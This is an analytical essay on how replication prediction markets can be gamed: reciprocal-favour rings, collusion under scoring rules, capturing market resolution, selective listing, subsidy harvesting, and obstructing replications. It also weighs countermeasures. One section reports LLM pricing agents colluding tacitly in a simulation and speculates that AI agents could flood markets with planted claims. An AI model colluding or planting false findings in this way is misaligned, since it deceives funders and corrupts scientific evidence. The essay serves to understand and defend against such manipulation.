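| Maya buys | gains $11.30 | loses $9.41 |
| Maya doesn't buy | gains $20.71 | $0 |

If they meet only once, Maya saves $9.41 by not buying, whatever Tom does. Tom can work this out too, so neither buys unless they trust each other or have a way to enforce the deal.

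They don't need a contract if new claims keep coming to market. Suppose each buys in every round until the other fails to, and then withdraws for good. Let δ be the weight Maya gives to the next round compared with the present one. If she keeps buying, she gains $11.30 in every round, which is worth 11.30/(1 − δ) in total. If she stops, she gains $20.71 once and nothing afterwards. She keeps buying as long as

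11.30/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.71, or δ ≥ 9.41/20.71 ≈ 0.45

The threshold is the cost of the favour divided by its value to the person who receives it. The weight δ covers both impatience and the chance of another round. If rounds are a year apart and Maya discounts the future at 5% a year, she needs to think another exchange is at least 48% likely. Two researchers in the same small field would often expect that. The arrangement fails if both know which round is the last. Neither would buy in that round, so neither would have a reason to buy in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

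Authors need less patience to exchange smaller favours. Pushing a price to 60% costs the buyer $2.04 on average and brings the other author $10, so the threshold drops to 20%. For a push to 52.5%, the threshold is 5%. Authors who barely trust each other can therefore start with small purchases and increase them later.

Tom also has to notice when Maya cheats. In an anonymous market he can see the price of his claim but not who moved it, so he might mistake a stranger's purchase for hers. If he notices only half the time, the threshold rises to 62%. He could also wrongly accuse her if she bought and a sceptic then brought the price back down. Maya can solve both problems by showing him her account.

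Members of a ring can also help each other by not trading, which leaves the organisers no trades to investigate. Suppose Tom knows that Maya's claim has only a 25% chance of replicating. Buying until the price reached 70.7% would cost him $31.45 on average, more than the $20.71 it would bring her. He could expect to make $13.08 by betting against the claim until the price fell to 25%, but this would cost her $25 outside the market. If neither bets against the other's weak claims, both gain, and the arrangement lasts as long as δ is at least 52%.

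### Favours that run in a circle

If a third author, Priya, joins the ring, no one has to return a favour directly. Maya buys Tom's claim, Tom buys Priya's, and Priya buys Maya's. Each still gains $11.30 on average, but an organiser who looks for pairs of authors buying each other's claims will find none.

Circles are more fragile if each member watches only their own price. If Maya stops buying, Tom notices and stops in the next round, and Priya notices a round later and stops buying Maya's claim. Maya receives one more free favour than she would in a ring of two. With n members, the punishment reaches her n − 1 rounds after she first cheats, so the condition becomes

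δ^(n−1) ≥ 0.45

This requires a δ of 67% for three members, 82% for five and 92% for ten. However, market prices are usually public. If every member checks all the others' prices and they all stop as soon as one price fails to rise, the required δ falls back to 45% for a ring of any size.

A larger ring can also split each favour into small trades. In a ring of eleven, ten members can together move the price of the eleventh member's claim to 70.7% for about $5.35 each. To a funder, this looks like ten researchers who independently found the claim convincing. Identity checks would expose one person running ten accounts, but they would not expose the ring, because each account belongs to a different person.

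Rings work best when most authors don't belong to them. If a funder supports only the claims with the highest prices, members gain at the expense of other authors. If every author joined and every price rose equally, the ranking would stay the same and each author would lose $9.41 without moving up.

### Hiding a disagreement to earn more

Forecasters can also collude to get more money out of the organisers, even if none of them cares about the price of any claim. The simplest case is a survey that pays for accuracy. Suppose the organisers deduct a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim holds, 0 if it fails). This rule is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster acting alone minimises her average penalty only by stating her true belief.

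Maya believes the chance is 40% and Tom believes it is 80%. If they both report 60% instead, their combined penalty falls by 0.08 whatever happens:

| Reports | Combined penalty if the claim holds | Combined penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

If a penalty of 1 costs $100, together they save $8. To split this equally, they agree that Maya will pay Tom $16 if the claim holds and Tom will pay Maya $24 if it fails. Each then ends up $4 better off than with honest reports, whether or not the claim holds. They have moved their disagreement from the survey into this side deal, which is a private bet on the claim at a price of 60%.

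Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that on a yes-or-no question, forecasters who disagree can coordinate their reports to raise their total payment whatever the outcome, under any strictly proper scoring rule. If the penalty is squared error and they all report their average belief, their total penalty falls by the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and that average, so a disagreement three times as large saves nine times as much. A website could do this without the forecasters' knowledge by collecting their honest forecasts, submitting the average under all their names, paying each of them what an honest report would have earned, and keeping the rest.

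The average in this example is still 60%, so organisers who want only an average still get it, but they lose money. They also can't see that the two forecasters disagreed, or find out later which of them was more accurate. With more forecasters, the average may change too. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters believe 40%, 50% and 90%. They are sure to profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%, so a ring that also wanted a high forecast could choose 63.7% instead of the true average of 60%.

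This trick is harder to use in an LMSR market. If Maya and Tom trade one after the other, only the starting and final prices affect their combined profit, so agreeing on an average earns them nothing extra. Chun and Shachter find that the ring is guaranteed a gain if an outsider trades before each member and the ring's trades don't affect what outsiders do. For example, suppose outsiders return the price to 50% before Maya's trade and again before Tom's. If Maya and Tom each move it to 62%, instead of Maya moving it to 40% and Tom to 80%, they make $18.40 more between them whatever the replication finds. Chun and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong", and a replication market with a few dozen trades would seldom meet them.

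### Payment rules that resist collusion

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could prevent guaranteed gains from collusion. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that works if nobody may report a probability too close to 0 or 1. But they estimate that with five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%, the organisers might have to make payments as large as 10^13. Dividing all payments by a huge number would make them affordable, but forecasters whose average report was near 50% would then earn almost the same whatever they reported.

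Freeman and colleagues also consider cruder rules, such as paying $1 to anyone whose report is on the correct side of 50%. Maya and Tom can't guarantee a gain under this rule. If they report honestly, exactly one of them earns the dollar, and if they agree on a side, they earn either two dollars or nothing. But the rule pays the same for 51% as for 99%, so nobody has a reason to state an exact probability.

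Neyman and Roughgarden solved the original problem without restricting the reports. Their rule pays each forecaster for their own accuracy and subtracts a multiple of the accuracy of everyone else's average forecast. Another term, which also depends only on the other reports, closes some remaining loopholes. A forecaster can't change the amount subtracted for other people's reports, so if she acts alone, she still does best by being honest. A ring that changes its average report earns less under at least one outcome, so it can never be certain of a gain.

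A ring can still expect to gain, though. Suppose three forecasters all believe the chance is 50%. If they all report 100%, each expects to score 1.5 points more than with honest reports. On average, each loses points for a worse forecast but gains more than that back, because fewer points are deducted for the accuracy of the other two. They are still taking a risk, since they would score less than with honest reports if the claim held and more if it failed.

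Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), still lists as an open question whether a proper rule can remove expected gains as well. It proves that if every member expects the ring as a whole to gain, they can split the money so that each expects to gain.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) claims to answer the question by pairing forecasters at random and paying each the difference between their own score and their partner's. The claim fails if ring members can pay each other. Suppose Maya and Tom take part with two outsiders. One time in three they are partners, and their combined payment is zero whatever they report, so colluding doesn't change their total. The other two times, each has an outsider as a partner, and by both reporting 60% they keep the full saving of 0.08. The proof considers only the case where two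 colluders are partners.

These schemes probably matter less than the exchange of favours in a research market that uses the LMSR. They matter more if organisers pay for survey forecasts or rank researchers by their accuracy.

### When ring members supply the verdict

Exchanging favours costs Maya and Tom $9.41 each because a replication eventually settles their contracts, and they can't make it succeed. If other traders' opinions settle the contracts instead, the ring may avoid this cost.

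*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market for questions that nobody can check, or that would cost too much to check. Traders arrive one at a time and trade once each, and after every trade the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final price is used in place of the outcome, so if it is 80%, a YES contract pays 80 cents. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, because they trade too close to the end to be scored against the final price.

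The design assumes that the final trader reports honestly and has information from enough other people that the trader being scored couldn't see. Each person's information must also be independent of the others' given the truth. An early trader who lies then has little effect on the final price, because the other evidence outweighs her report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that nobody gains by being the only one to lie, but their proof doesn't cover a group of traders who lie together. If everyone repeats the opening price, nobody earns anything, because the market pays only for improvements.

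Suppose Maya spends $91.63 on YES contracts and moves the price from 50% to 80%. If the final trader is honest and returns the price to 50%, she loses $22.31. If Tom trades last and leaves the price at 80%, her 139 contracts pay $110.90, so she makes $19.27, plus $30 from outside the market because the final price is 30 points higher. Tom gets his flat fee either way, so he loses no money by lying. Maya profits on average if a ring member makes the final trade at least 31% of the time. Random closing stops the ring from choosing who trades last, but a ring that makes a third of the trades will, on average, make the last one about a third of the time.

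Srinivasan and colleagues mention that organisers could put trusted people in the final positions, which would stop the ring from supplying the verdict. They also suggest averaging several final reports, mainly to make payments less erratic. Averaging would also weaken any one member's influence. They have not tested the design with real traders.

Organisers could also let a panel vote. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) describes contracts that pay the fraction of judges who vote that the event happened. With five judges, one vote changes the payout by 20 cents per contract, or $27.73 on Maya's 139 contracts. Trading fees fund a reward that gives judges a reason to vote honestly, provided that no judge has spent too much in the market. But that result assumes that all the other judges vote honestly. Two ring members on the panel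 could add $55.45 to Maya's payout, and they would not have to worry about disagreeing with each other. Choosing the judges after trading closes, as Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock suggest, makes it harder for a ring to plan this.

### Rings in peer review and among AI agents

Researchers have formed rings like these in peer review. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes authors who submitted papers to the same conference and secretly told each other the titles, although reviewers weren't supposed to know who had written each paper. They then volunteered to review each other's papers and reviewed them favourably. Their reward was much like Maya's, since an accepted paper helps an author's career whether or not its findings are true.

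Such rings are hard to detect from requests to review. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of conference data. When ten colluders asked to review all of each other's papers, no algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by more than 31%. In one dataset, undetected rings could get their members assigned to review up to 30% of one another's papers.

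A research market would give investigators more evidence than peer review does. Ring members who buy contracts at inflated prices lose money on average, whereas requesting a review costs nothing. But traders, unlike reviewers, don't have to explain their decisions in a report that an editor can read and question.

AI agents may collude without an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents based on GPT-4 that set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over many rounds. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

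It is less certain whether agents would learn to exchange favours in a research market. A firm in the simulation saw its rival's price and its own profit after every round, so it could quickly learn that undercutting led to retaliation. An author who trades might wait months for a grant that depended on a price, and wouldn't know which trader had helped raise it. Agents that run thousands of short experiments a day would get feedback much sooner. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how well current agents would sustain such an exchange.

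### Telling a ring from honest specialists

Researchers in the same field often buy each other's claims honestly, because they use the same methods, believe the same theories and know which laboratories do careful work. If Maya and Tom both think their shared method is sound, each may buy the other's claim without expecting a favour in return. Their trades would look the same as those of colluding authors. Copies of one AI model could also trade alike because they share beliefs.

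Traders acting independently will produce many suspicious patterns by chance. Suppose 45 researchers each have one claim in the market, and each has an independent 20% chance of buying any other researcher's claim. Of the 990 possible pairs, about 40 will buy each other's claims. About 227 circles of three will also form, in which each researcher buys the next one's claim. Real researchers know some colleagues' work much better than others', so their purchases would cluster and produce even more of these patterns.

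Organisers could compare a trader's purchases of colleagues' claims with their purchases of strangers' claims. An honest specialist should be about as willing to buy a stranger's claim as a colleague's if the method, sample size and p-value are similar. Someone who buys only colleagues' claims looks more suspicious, but may know more about their work.

Maya's profits are another clue. If she honestly believes 70.7% and her belief is well founded, about 71% of the claims she pushes to that price should replicate, compared with about 50% if she is bidding up even-chance claims as a favour. With 23 settled claims, chance alone typically shifts the replication rate by about ten points, so a gap of 21 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. The first round of the 2015 markets had only 23 claims in total, and two ring members might have had one each. Losses wouldn't prove collusion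 either, because honest traders in replication markets have also been too optimistic.

The clearest sign of a ring would be a trader who stops buying a colleague's claims after the colleague fails to buy hers. An honest specialist has no reason to do this, because she can learn little about the colleague's next claim from the missed purchase. But members of a ring that works well never have to punish each other, so the organisers would rarely see this. Messages between the members would be better evidence, if the organisers could get them.

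Suppose a test catches 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If five of the 990 pairs are colluding, it will flag four of them along with about 49 honest pairs. More than nine in ten accusations would be false, and many of the people wrongly accused would be the specialists whose knowledge is most useful to the market.

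## Choosing which claims are listed

An author who decides which of her claims go on the market can mislead funders without trading. Suppose she has ten claims, five with a 90% chance of replicating and five with a 30% chance, and each claim's market price matches its chance of replicating. A funder who looks up her record sees an average price of 60% if she lists all ten, but 90% if she lists only the five strong ones.

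To get that average by trading, she would have to push five prices from 30% to 90%. With b = $100, she would expect to lose about $103 on each, or $516 in total. Leaving the weak claims off the market costs her nothing and gives the organisers nothing to investigate. Every listed price is still correct, and about nine in ten of the listed claims will replicate. The funder is misled only if he treats those five claims as a representative sample of her work.

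A single paper can contain many claims to choose from. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* identified every eligible claim in 200 papers, 3,066 in total, or about 15 per paper.

### Reading silence as bad news

The funder could protect himself by assuming the worst about any claim he isn't shown. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that when buyers are this suspicious, sellers who can prove the quality of their goods have to reveal it, even if it is mediocre.

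Suppose five authors have one claim each, and the claims have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of being true. The funder knows these figures but not which author has which, and listing a claim reveals its chance. With nothing listed, the funder rates every claim at 50%, so the authors with the 90% and 70% claims gain by listing. The remaining three claims average 30%, so the author with the 50% claim now gains by listing too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the author with the 30% claim also lists. Only the 10% claim stays unlisted, and the funder can infer its chance because the other four are known.

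This reasoning fails if the funder doesn't know which authors have a finished study to list. Ronald Dye made this point in 1985 about company managers, who may stay silent because they have no news. Suppose there are five more authors who have no finished study, and whose future claims the funder would rate at 50% on average. The authors at 30% and 10% can now stay silent too, because the funder can't tell them apart from these five. The seven silent authors average about 41%, which is higher than either of the two would get by listing, but about nine points too low for the five with no study.

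An author with ten claims benefits from listing only her five strong ones, because a funder can't tell whether she is holding back five weak ones or has only produced five.

### Collecting the subsidy

Authors can also profit from trading on safe claims. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. An author who runs another version of the experiment might be 95% sure that it will replicate. If the market opens at 50%, she spends $230 on YES contracts, which raises the price to 95%. She makes $64 if the replication succeeds and loses the $230 if it fails. By the formula given earlier, her expected profit is about $49.50, compared with the sponsor's maximum loss of $69.30. With a $100 account, she could raise the price only to 82% but would still expect to gain $41.54.

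The sponsor's money is supposed to buy information. In *Social Epistemology*, Hanson (1995) described the market maker's bankroll as an "information prize" for whoever arrives first with relevant information. A researcher whose results disagreed with the current price could expect to profit even if nobody else traded. But that profit also depends on the opening price, which the organisers chose. Any psychologist would have known that 50% was too low, so the sponsor pays almost $50 for a fact that is already in the textbooks.

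Other traders want the same profit, and if one of them raises the price to 95% first, the author gets nothing. She has an advantage because she knows when the market will open. Organisers could reduce this advantage by announcing a claim several days before trading starts.

Hanson partly intended researchers to look for subsidies in this way. He suggested that someone with a finding of unclear importance could word a question close to it, then try to convince a funding agency that the question was interesting. The agency can then refuse a subsidy for the colour-naming experiment. If every listed claim gets a subsidy automatically, nobody has to judge whether the answer is worth paying for.

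A fixed prize pool limits what the sponsor pays. SCORE, the programme that collected forecasts on 3,000 claims, had a pool of about $9,000 for each monthly round of its markets, and the organisers planned to divide it according to the points each trader earned. Under that rule, an author who listed safe claims would take money from other traders instead of the sponsor.

### Betting against one's own claim

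With b = $100 and an opening price of 50%, an author's expected profit depends only on how far her belief is from 50%. If she is 95% sure that a claim will fail, she can expect to make as much by buying NO as she would by buying YES if she were 95% sure it would hold.

| Chance that the claim will replicate | Expected trading profit |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0 |
| 70% or 30% | $8.23 |
| 90% or 10% | $36.81 |
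| 95% or 5% | $49.46 |
| 99% or 1% | $63.71 |

The author with ten claims could therefore earn $41 by listing the five weak ones and pushing their prices down to the right level. But keeping them off the market would give her a good record, which is probably worth more to her.

The same table shows why an author might produce bad research. If she tests a treatment that does nothing and measures twenty unrelated outcomes, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05, and she publishes that one. A second laboratory will find the same effect at most one time in twenty, so she lists the claim, buys NO and expects to gain at least $49.46. A real discovery would earn her no more than that and be much harder to make.

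She can make more if the paper convinces people. The average price in the pooled data on 103 findings was 63%. If she waits until traders have raised the price of her claim to that level before she buys NO, her expected profit is about $77, and the extra money comes from people who believed her paper.

Hanson discussed a similar danger, which he called moral hazard. He noted that if people can bet on someone's lifespan, one of them may commit murder to win. He expected less trouble with basic questions about nature, because nobody can change the answers. Replication markets lack that protection because their contracts are about whether a particular study will hold up, and the study's author can make sure that it won't.

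For a psychologist using her own name, $50 or even $77 is poor compensation for a failed replication. The scheme makes more sense for an AI agent that can produce thousands of claims, or with a larger b. At b = $1,000, every figure in the table is ten times higher.

### Wording, splitting and timing

The person who lists a claim may also choose its exact wording, which can matter as much as the science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares 13 ways of deciding whether a replication succeeded. Under the most lenient, which pools the old and new data, 74.8% of papers passed. Under the strictest, which requires the original effect to fall within the new study's confidence interval, 28.6% passed. The samples differ slightly because not every method could be applied to every paper. An author who put the lenient rule in the claim's detailed terms and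 bought YES from a 50% opening would expect to make about $13. If she used the strict rule and bought NO, she would expect to make about $9. Neither bet requires her to know anything about her own study that other traders don't.

Hanson recognised that a claim's fine print might differ from its short summary, and he mostly advised buyers to beware. He also warned about what he called sucker bets. If a stranger offers to bet on an odd subject, "the fact that they are making an offer gives you information", and it is wise to decline even if the bet looks impossible to lose.

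An invented example shows how much traders can learn from a lister's trade. Suppose a claim looks 80% likely to hold from its summary, but one listing in ten has a trick in the fine print that guarantees the claim will fail. Before anyone trades, a careful reader should put the claim's chance at 72%. Suppose also that listers with a trick always buy NO, and honest listers do so one time in nine. If the lister then buys NO, the chance of a trick rises to 50%, and the chance that the claim will hold drops to 40%.

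A listing can also be evidence that a claim is true. An author who wants an impressive record lists the claims she trusts most, while one who wants trading profits lists claims that other people are likely to misjudge. The market maker has to keep offering trades, but traders who don't know the author's motive may stay away, and then nobody will correct the price.

Hanson proposed several ways to encourage clear wording. Whoever worded a claim could earn a royalty from its traders, who would prefer writers with a reputation for clarity. If a hastily worded claim attracted enough money, judges could be paid to replace it with a better version. These ideas help more with vague claims than with clear but irrelevant ones.

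The philosopher Michael Thicke objects that markets need questions somebody can settle, and that reducing a theory to such a question can distort it. The theory behind the walking study might be that exercise helps people think creatively, but the contract is only about ten minutes of walking, a set of anagrams and a p-value. An author could choose an easy test and let readers take the contract's high price as support for the whole theory.

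In *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection*, Hanson replies that Thicke holds markets to an ideal standard. He compares this to rejecting a helicopter because teleportation would be faster, when the alternative is a rowing boat. He has a point, since journal authors also choose convenient measures and draw large conclusions from them. But a subsidised market could make the habit worse, because authors would earn money from a well-chosen question as well as getting a publication.

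An author can also split one result into several claims. If she splits the colour-naming experiment into five contracts, covering average speed, number of errors and so on, each gets its own subsidy. She then expects to collect $247 instead of $49.46, although all five depend on much the same fact. Splitting improves her record too. With one claim at 90% and another at 30%, her average is 60%. Splitting the strong claim into five raises her average to 80%, and she can still truthfully say that she listed everything.

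Counting papers instead of claims can change the result even when nobody is cheating. In SCORE's replications, 55.1% of claims held up, but 49.3% of papers did when the researchers weighted each paper equally, however many of its claims they tested.

The author can also choose when to list a claim. Suppose, as before, that one in ten hypotheses is true, so readers of a single significant result should expect it to replicate 53% of the time. She privately repeats her experiment first and lists the claim only if the repeat succeeds, which raises the chance of another success to 77%. A failed repeat would lower it to 25%. She could also open the market two days before a funder's deadline, which would leave sceptics little time to read the paper.

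### Who chose the claims in past projects

Authors have had little opportunity to influence which of their claims replication markets list, because other people chose them. *Prediction Markets for Science* (Peng, 2015) quotes an account in which Dreber and colleagues picked from replications that the Reproducibility Project had already planned. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe markets whose organisers picked well-cited classics. An average price for famous experiments is a poor guide to ordinary ones, but neither selection method gave authors control over their own records.

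SCORE went further by sampling papers at random. According to Gordon, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, drew 3,000 papers, balanced across groups, from about 30,000 in 62 journals. It took one claim from each paper. Separate teams collected the forecasts, so the people who ran the markets didn't choose which claims to list.

The centre's staff also had a procedure for reducing a paper to a question that a replication could settle. They started with a finding in the abstract, found the matching hypothesis in the main text, and traced it to a specific statistical result. They didn't promise that this was the paper's most important claim, because they had found importance too hard to define in trials. Thicke's objection therefore still applies, but the person simplifying the claim had no bet on it.

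The centre drew a further random sample of 600 papers as candidates for testing and didn't tell the forecasters which ones they were. This prevented traders from concentrating on those claims. The selection after that was not random, because researchers started the replications that they had the skills, money and interest to carry out. By the end of the programme, psychology made up 24% of the 3,900 papers in the full sample but 35% of those with completed replications. An author who chose her own listings could exploit this by picking claims that are expensive to test, such as those that require following people for ten years, so that their prices might never be checked against a replication.

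### Opening prices and listing fees

Organisers can make safe claims much less profitable by opening them at a realistic price. If the colour-naming claim opens at 90% instead of 50%, the author's expected profit falls from $49.46 to about $1.70. She has to spend $69 to move the price from 90% to 95%, and she makes only $5.41 if the replication succeeds.

SCORE's organisers based opening prices on how often findings with similar p-values had replicated in earlier projects. Claims opened at 80% if the original p-value was 0.001 or less, at 40% if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 30% if it was higher. This works well unless authors choose the listings, in which case a high opening price makes it more profitable to bet against a claim that looks likely to replicate but isn't.

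| Opening price | Expected profit on a claim with a 95% chance | Expected profit on a claim with a 5% chance | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $49.46 | $49.46 | $69.31 |
| 80% | $9.39 | $134.16 | $160.94 |
| 90% | $1.67 | $199.42 | $230.26 |

If a market's opening price depends on the p-value, as under SCORE's rules, an author who planned to bet against her own false finding would want the lowest p-value she could get. If she could get it just below 0.001, the market would open at 80% instead of 40%, and her expected profit would rise from $33 to $134. So although opening prices based on past results protect well against trivial claims, they protect poorly against planted ones.

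A listing fee reduces the profit from both. A $50 fee would make listing the colour-naming claim unprofitable if the market opened at 50%. But fees first discourage authors from listing the claims whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and replicating those claims would often teach people more. With a $10 fee, an author who lists only for trading profit would leave out every claim with between about a 28% and 72% chance of replicating, because her knowledge of it would earn her less than the fee. A fee also gives authors an innocent reason not to list a claim, which makes it harder for funders to treat a missing claim as bad news.

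A charge on winnings has a different drawback, which is that it would make the forecast worse. Hanson's *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* discusses a proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander under which anyone could post any theory, such as "grapes cure cancer", and a tax of roughly 10% on winning payouts would fund experiments. In the market with b = $100, this tax would cut the author's expected profit on the 95% claim to about $28. She would also stop buying at 85.5%, because a 95% chance of receiving 90 cents is worth only 85.5 cents to her.

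A more useful safeguard in Alexander's plan is that science funders would subsidise only some markets. Anyone could list a trivial claim, but without a subsidy its author could win only what other traders were willing to bet.

### Registers and random draws

The funder cannot learn from any of these charges or prices about claims that an author left out, so he needs a list of everything she has produced. Organisers could require authors to register every study before collecting data, as medical researchers already do for many clinical trials. The funder would then see that the author has ten claims and listed five. He could treat the other five as probably weak, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument would apply again.

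Registration works only as well as organisers enforce it. An author might run a small, unregistered pilot and register the study only if the pilot succeeds. She could also register one strong result as five studies, so organisers would need to decide what counts as a separate claim.

With a complete register, organisers could choose the listings by drawing claims at random. If they draw five of the author's ten, the average is expected to be 60% and will typically fall within about ten points of that. The chance of drawing exactly the five strong claims is one in 252. A random draw also makes it harder to collect subsidies or plant a weak claim, because the author can't count on any particular claim being listed. She can still produce more claims of the kind she wants drawn.

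Drawing claims from published papers is easier because nobody has to keep a register, but even a random draw can't undo selection that happened before publication. In the 200 papers that SCORE's researchers searched in full, 89.6% of the claims were statistically significant. Without selective reporting, a figure that high would require most studies of real effects to succeed, so authors and journals probably left out nonsignificant results.

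Organisers could also let authors propose claims and have someone else decide which to list. The economist Edward Leamer sketched this in 1986 and called it a "half-baked scheme". Hanson quotes him in *Leamer’s 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*. Authors would propose bets on "interesting and decidable events", and journals would judge whether they were interesting enough. An editor could turn down the colour-naming experiment, or refuse to list one result five times. But editors who favour interesting claims may favour surprising ones, which could be less likely to replicate.

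Leamer also expected authors to offer bid-ask spreads, meaning a price at which they would buy a contract and a slightly higher one at which they would sell. Having to honour both prices would discourage sucker bets. An author who believed that her claim was 95% safe couldn't offer to trade at around 50%, because other people could then buy from her at a price she thought far too low. She would have to quote prices near 95%, which would reveal her opinion before anyone else traded.

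## Influencing the test that settles the market

An author who has bet on her own claim can also make money by changing the result of the replication. Suppose she wrote the walking study and spends her whole $100 account on YES in the market with b = $100 that opens at 50%. She gets 149 contracts, so each percentage point she adds to the chance of a successful replication raises her expected payout by $1.49. If she had bought NO, she would gain the same amount for each point she took away.

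### Help and obstruction

A replication team may ask the author for the original anagrams, advice on the procedure, or an explanation of what the study was meant to show. Each request gives her a chance to affect the result.

| Stage | Useful help | What a YES position rewards | What a NO position rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Sending everything used in the original study | Sending only the anagrams that worked best | Sending them late, incomplete or not at all |
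| Protocol | Pointing out mistakes in the procedure | Asking for a larger sample | Approving a sample that is too small |
| Success criterion | Explaining which result the claim depends on | Counting any effect in the right direction | Requiring an effect as large as the original |
| Verdict | Reporting errors in the analysis | Disputing only a failure | Disputing only a success |

An author's advice to a replication team can be scientifically sound and also profit her, so self-interest can be hard to detect. Suppose walking really does help, by half a standard deviation. A replication with 30 people in each group would then have a 48% chance of a significant result, compared with 94% for one with 100 in each group. Using the larger sample is sound advice, but an author with 149 YES contracts also gains about $69 on average if she persuades the team to do it.

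An author's advice to the team running the test is legitimate if it makes the test more accurate whichever side she has bet on. Outsiders can check when she gave the advice but not her motives for giving it. If the team publishes its sample size before trading opens, the other traders can take it into account and she gains no advantage from it. If she persuades the team to change the sample afterwards, traders who have already bet will have bet on a different test from the one the team runs.

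Obstructing a replication is probably easier than dishonestly helping it, because missing instructions can keep a real effect from replicating, while even good materials won't make a nonexistent effect replicate reliably. Suppose the walking study has an even chance of replicating, and the author can cut this to 20% by withholding the original anagrams. She spends $91.63 on NO, which lowers the price to 20%, and expects to make $19.27. The price then correctly forecasts the replication, but it will mislead a funder who takes it as evidence about the effect of walking.

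For most authors, $19 would not make up for a failed replication of their own work. The temptation is greater if an author has already decided to bet against her claim, or if the market is larger. Raising b to protect the price also increases the temptation. At b = $1,000, a trader needs ten times as many contracts to move the price to a given level, so each point of influence over the result is worth ten times as much to her.

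In one of the 2015 markets, even a careless replication could have helped traders who held YES. The original study had reported no effect, so Dreber and colleagues counted the replication as a success if it also found no significant effect. A small or badly run experiment would probably have met that criterion. Dreber and colleagues don't report what the original authors did to help or hinder the replications, so the 2015 markets provide no evidence of how often authors do either.

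### Employees who bet on their own projects

Companies have the same problem when employees trade on projects they work on. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Each employee chooses how many contracts to hold and how much effort to spend on helping or hindering the project. Employees who think the project is more likely to meet its deadline than the market price implies buy YES and help, while those who think it is less likely buy NO and hinder.

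The model measures influence by its effect on the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the employee's probability that the project will succeed. An influence of m adds m to the log-odds. For example, an influence of 0.4 raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but raises 90% only to 93%. More influence costs more, and each additional unit costs more than the one before. For the type of risk preferences they assume, Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition for the best choice simplifies to

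c′(m) = (π − p)/A

Here c′(m) is the cost of one more unit of influence, p is the market price, and A measures how much the employee dislikes risk. An employee whose belief matches the price has no reason to interfere. The further her belief is from the price, the more she bets and the more she is willing to spend to make her side win.

The model has no liquidity parameter, so market size is represented by the size of the bets. If every employee disliked risk half as much, their positions would be twice as large, and the same gap between belief and price would make the last unit of influence worth twice as much to them. Adding employees doesn't weaken anyone's incentive, because in the model each can still affect the project as much as before.

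In an invented example, two equally cautious employees (A = 0.01 per dollar) put a project's chance of success at 70% and 30%. The market price is 50%, and influence of size m costs $50 × m². The optimist holds about 85 YES contracts and spends $2 helping the project, while the pessimist holds as many NO contracts and spends $2 hindering it. Their efforts cancel out, so they waste $4 without changing the project's chance of success.

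The efforts don't cancel if the evidence favours one side. Suppose bad news would lower the price to 25% if nobody interfered. The optimist's belief is now closer to 50%, where the same effort changes the probability most, so he spends $1.82 while the pessimist spends 84 cents. The price ends at about 26%. With two such employees, manipulation moves the price towards 50% but never past it.

The price in this model is still a correct probability, in the sense that it combines the traders' average starting belief with all the evidence and manipulation. But it is the probability of success for a project that the betting has already changed. In a research market, it would be the chance that the claim survives a test with interested authors involved. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased under other risk preferences. They also assume that no employee tries to move the price, and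 leave measuring outcome manipulation to later work.

### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed trading at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of fuels and basic materials that the published version (2015) calls "Firm X". They used mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, to compare the market forecasts with those of company experts.

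| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun topics | Weekly sales, new car features | Economic and political events |
| Error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The markets did well, given that they offered small prizes or none. Ford's result is the most impressive because its experts made official forecasts that the company used to plan production. But the comparison covers only six car models over 13 weeks, and the difference could be due to chance. At Google and Koch, Cowgill and Zitzewitz had to infer the expert forecasts from the ranges that experts chose when setting up the contracts.

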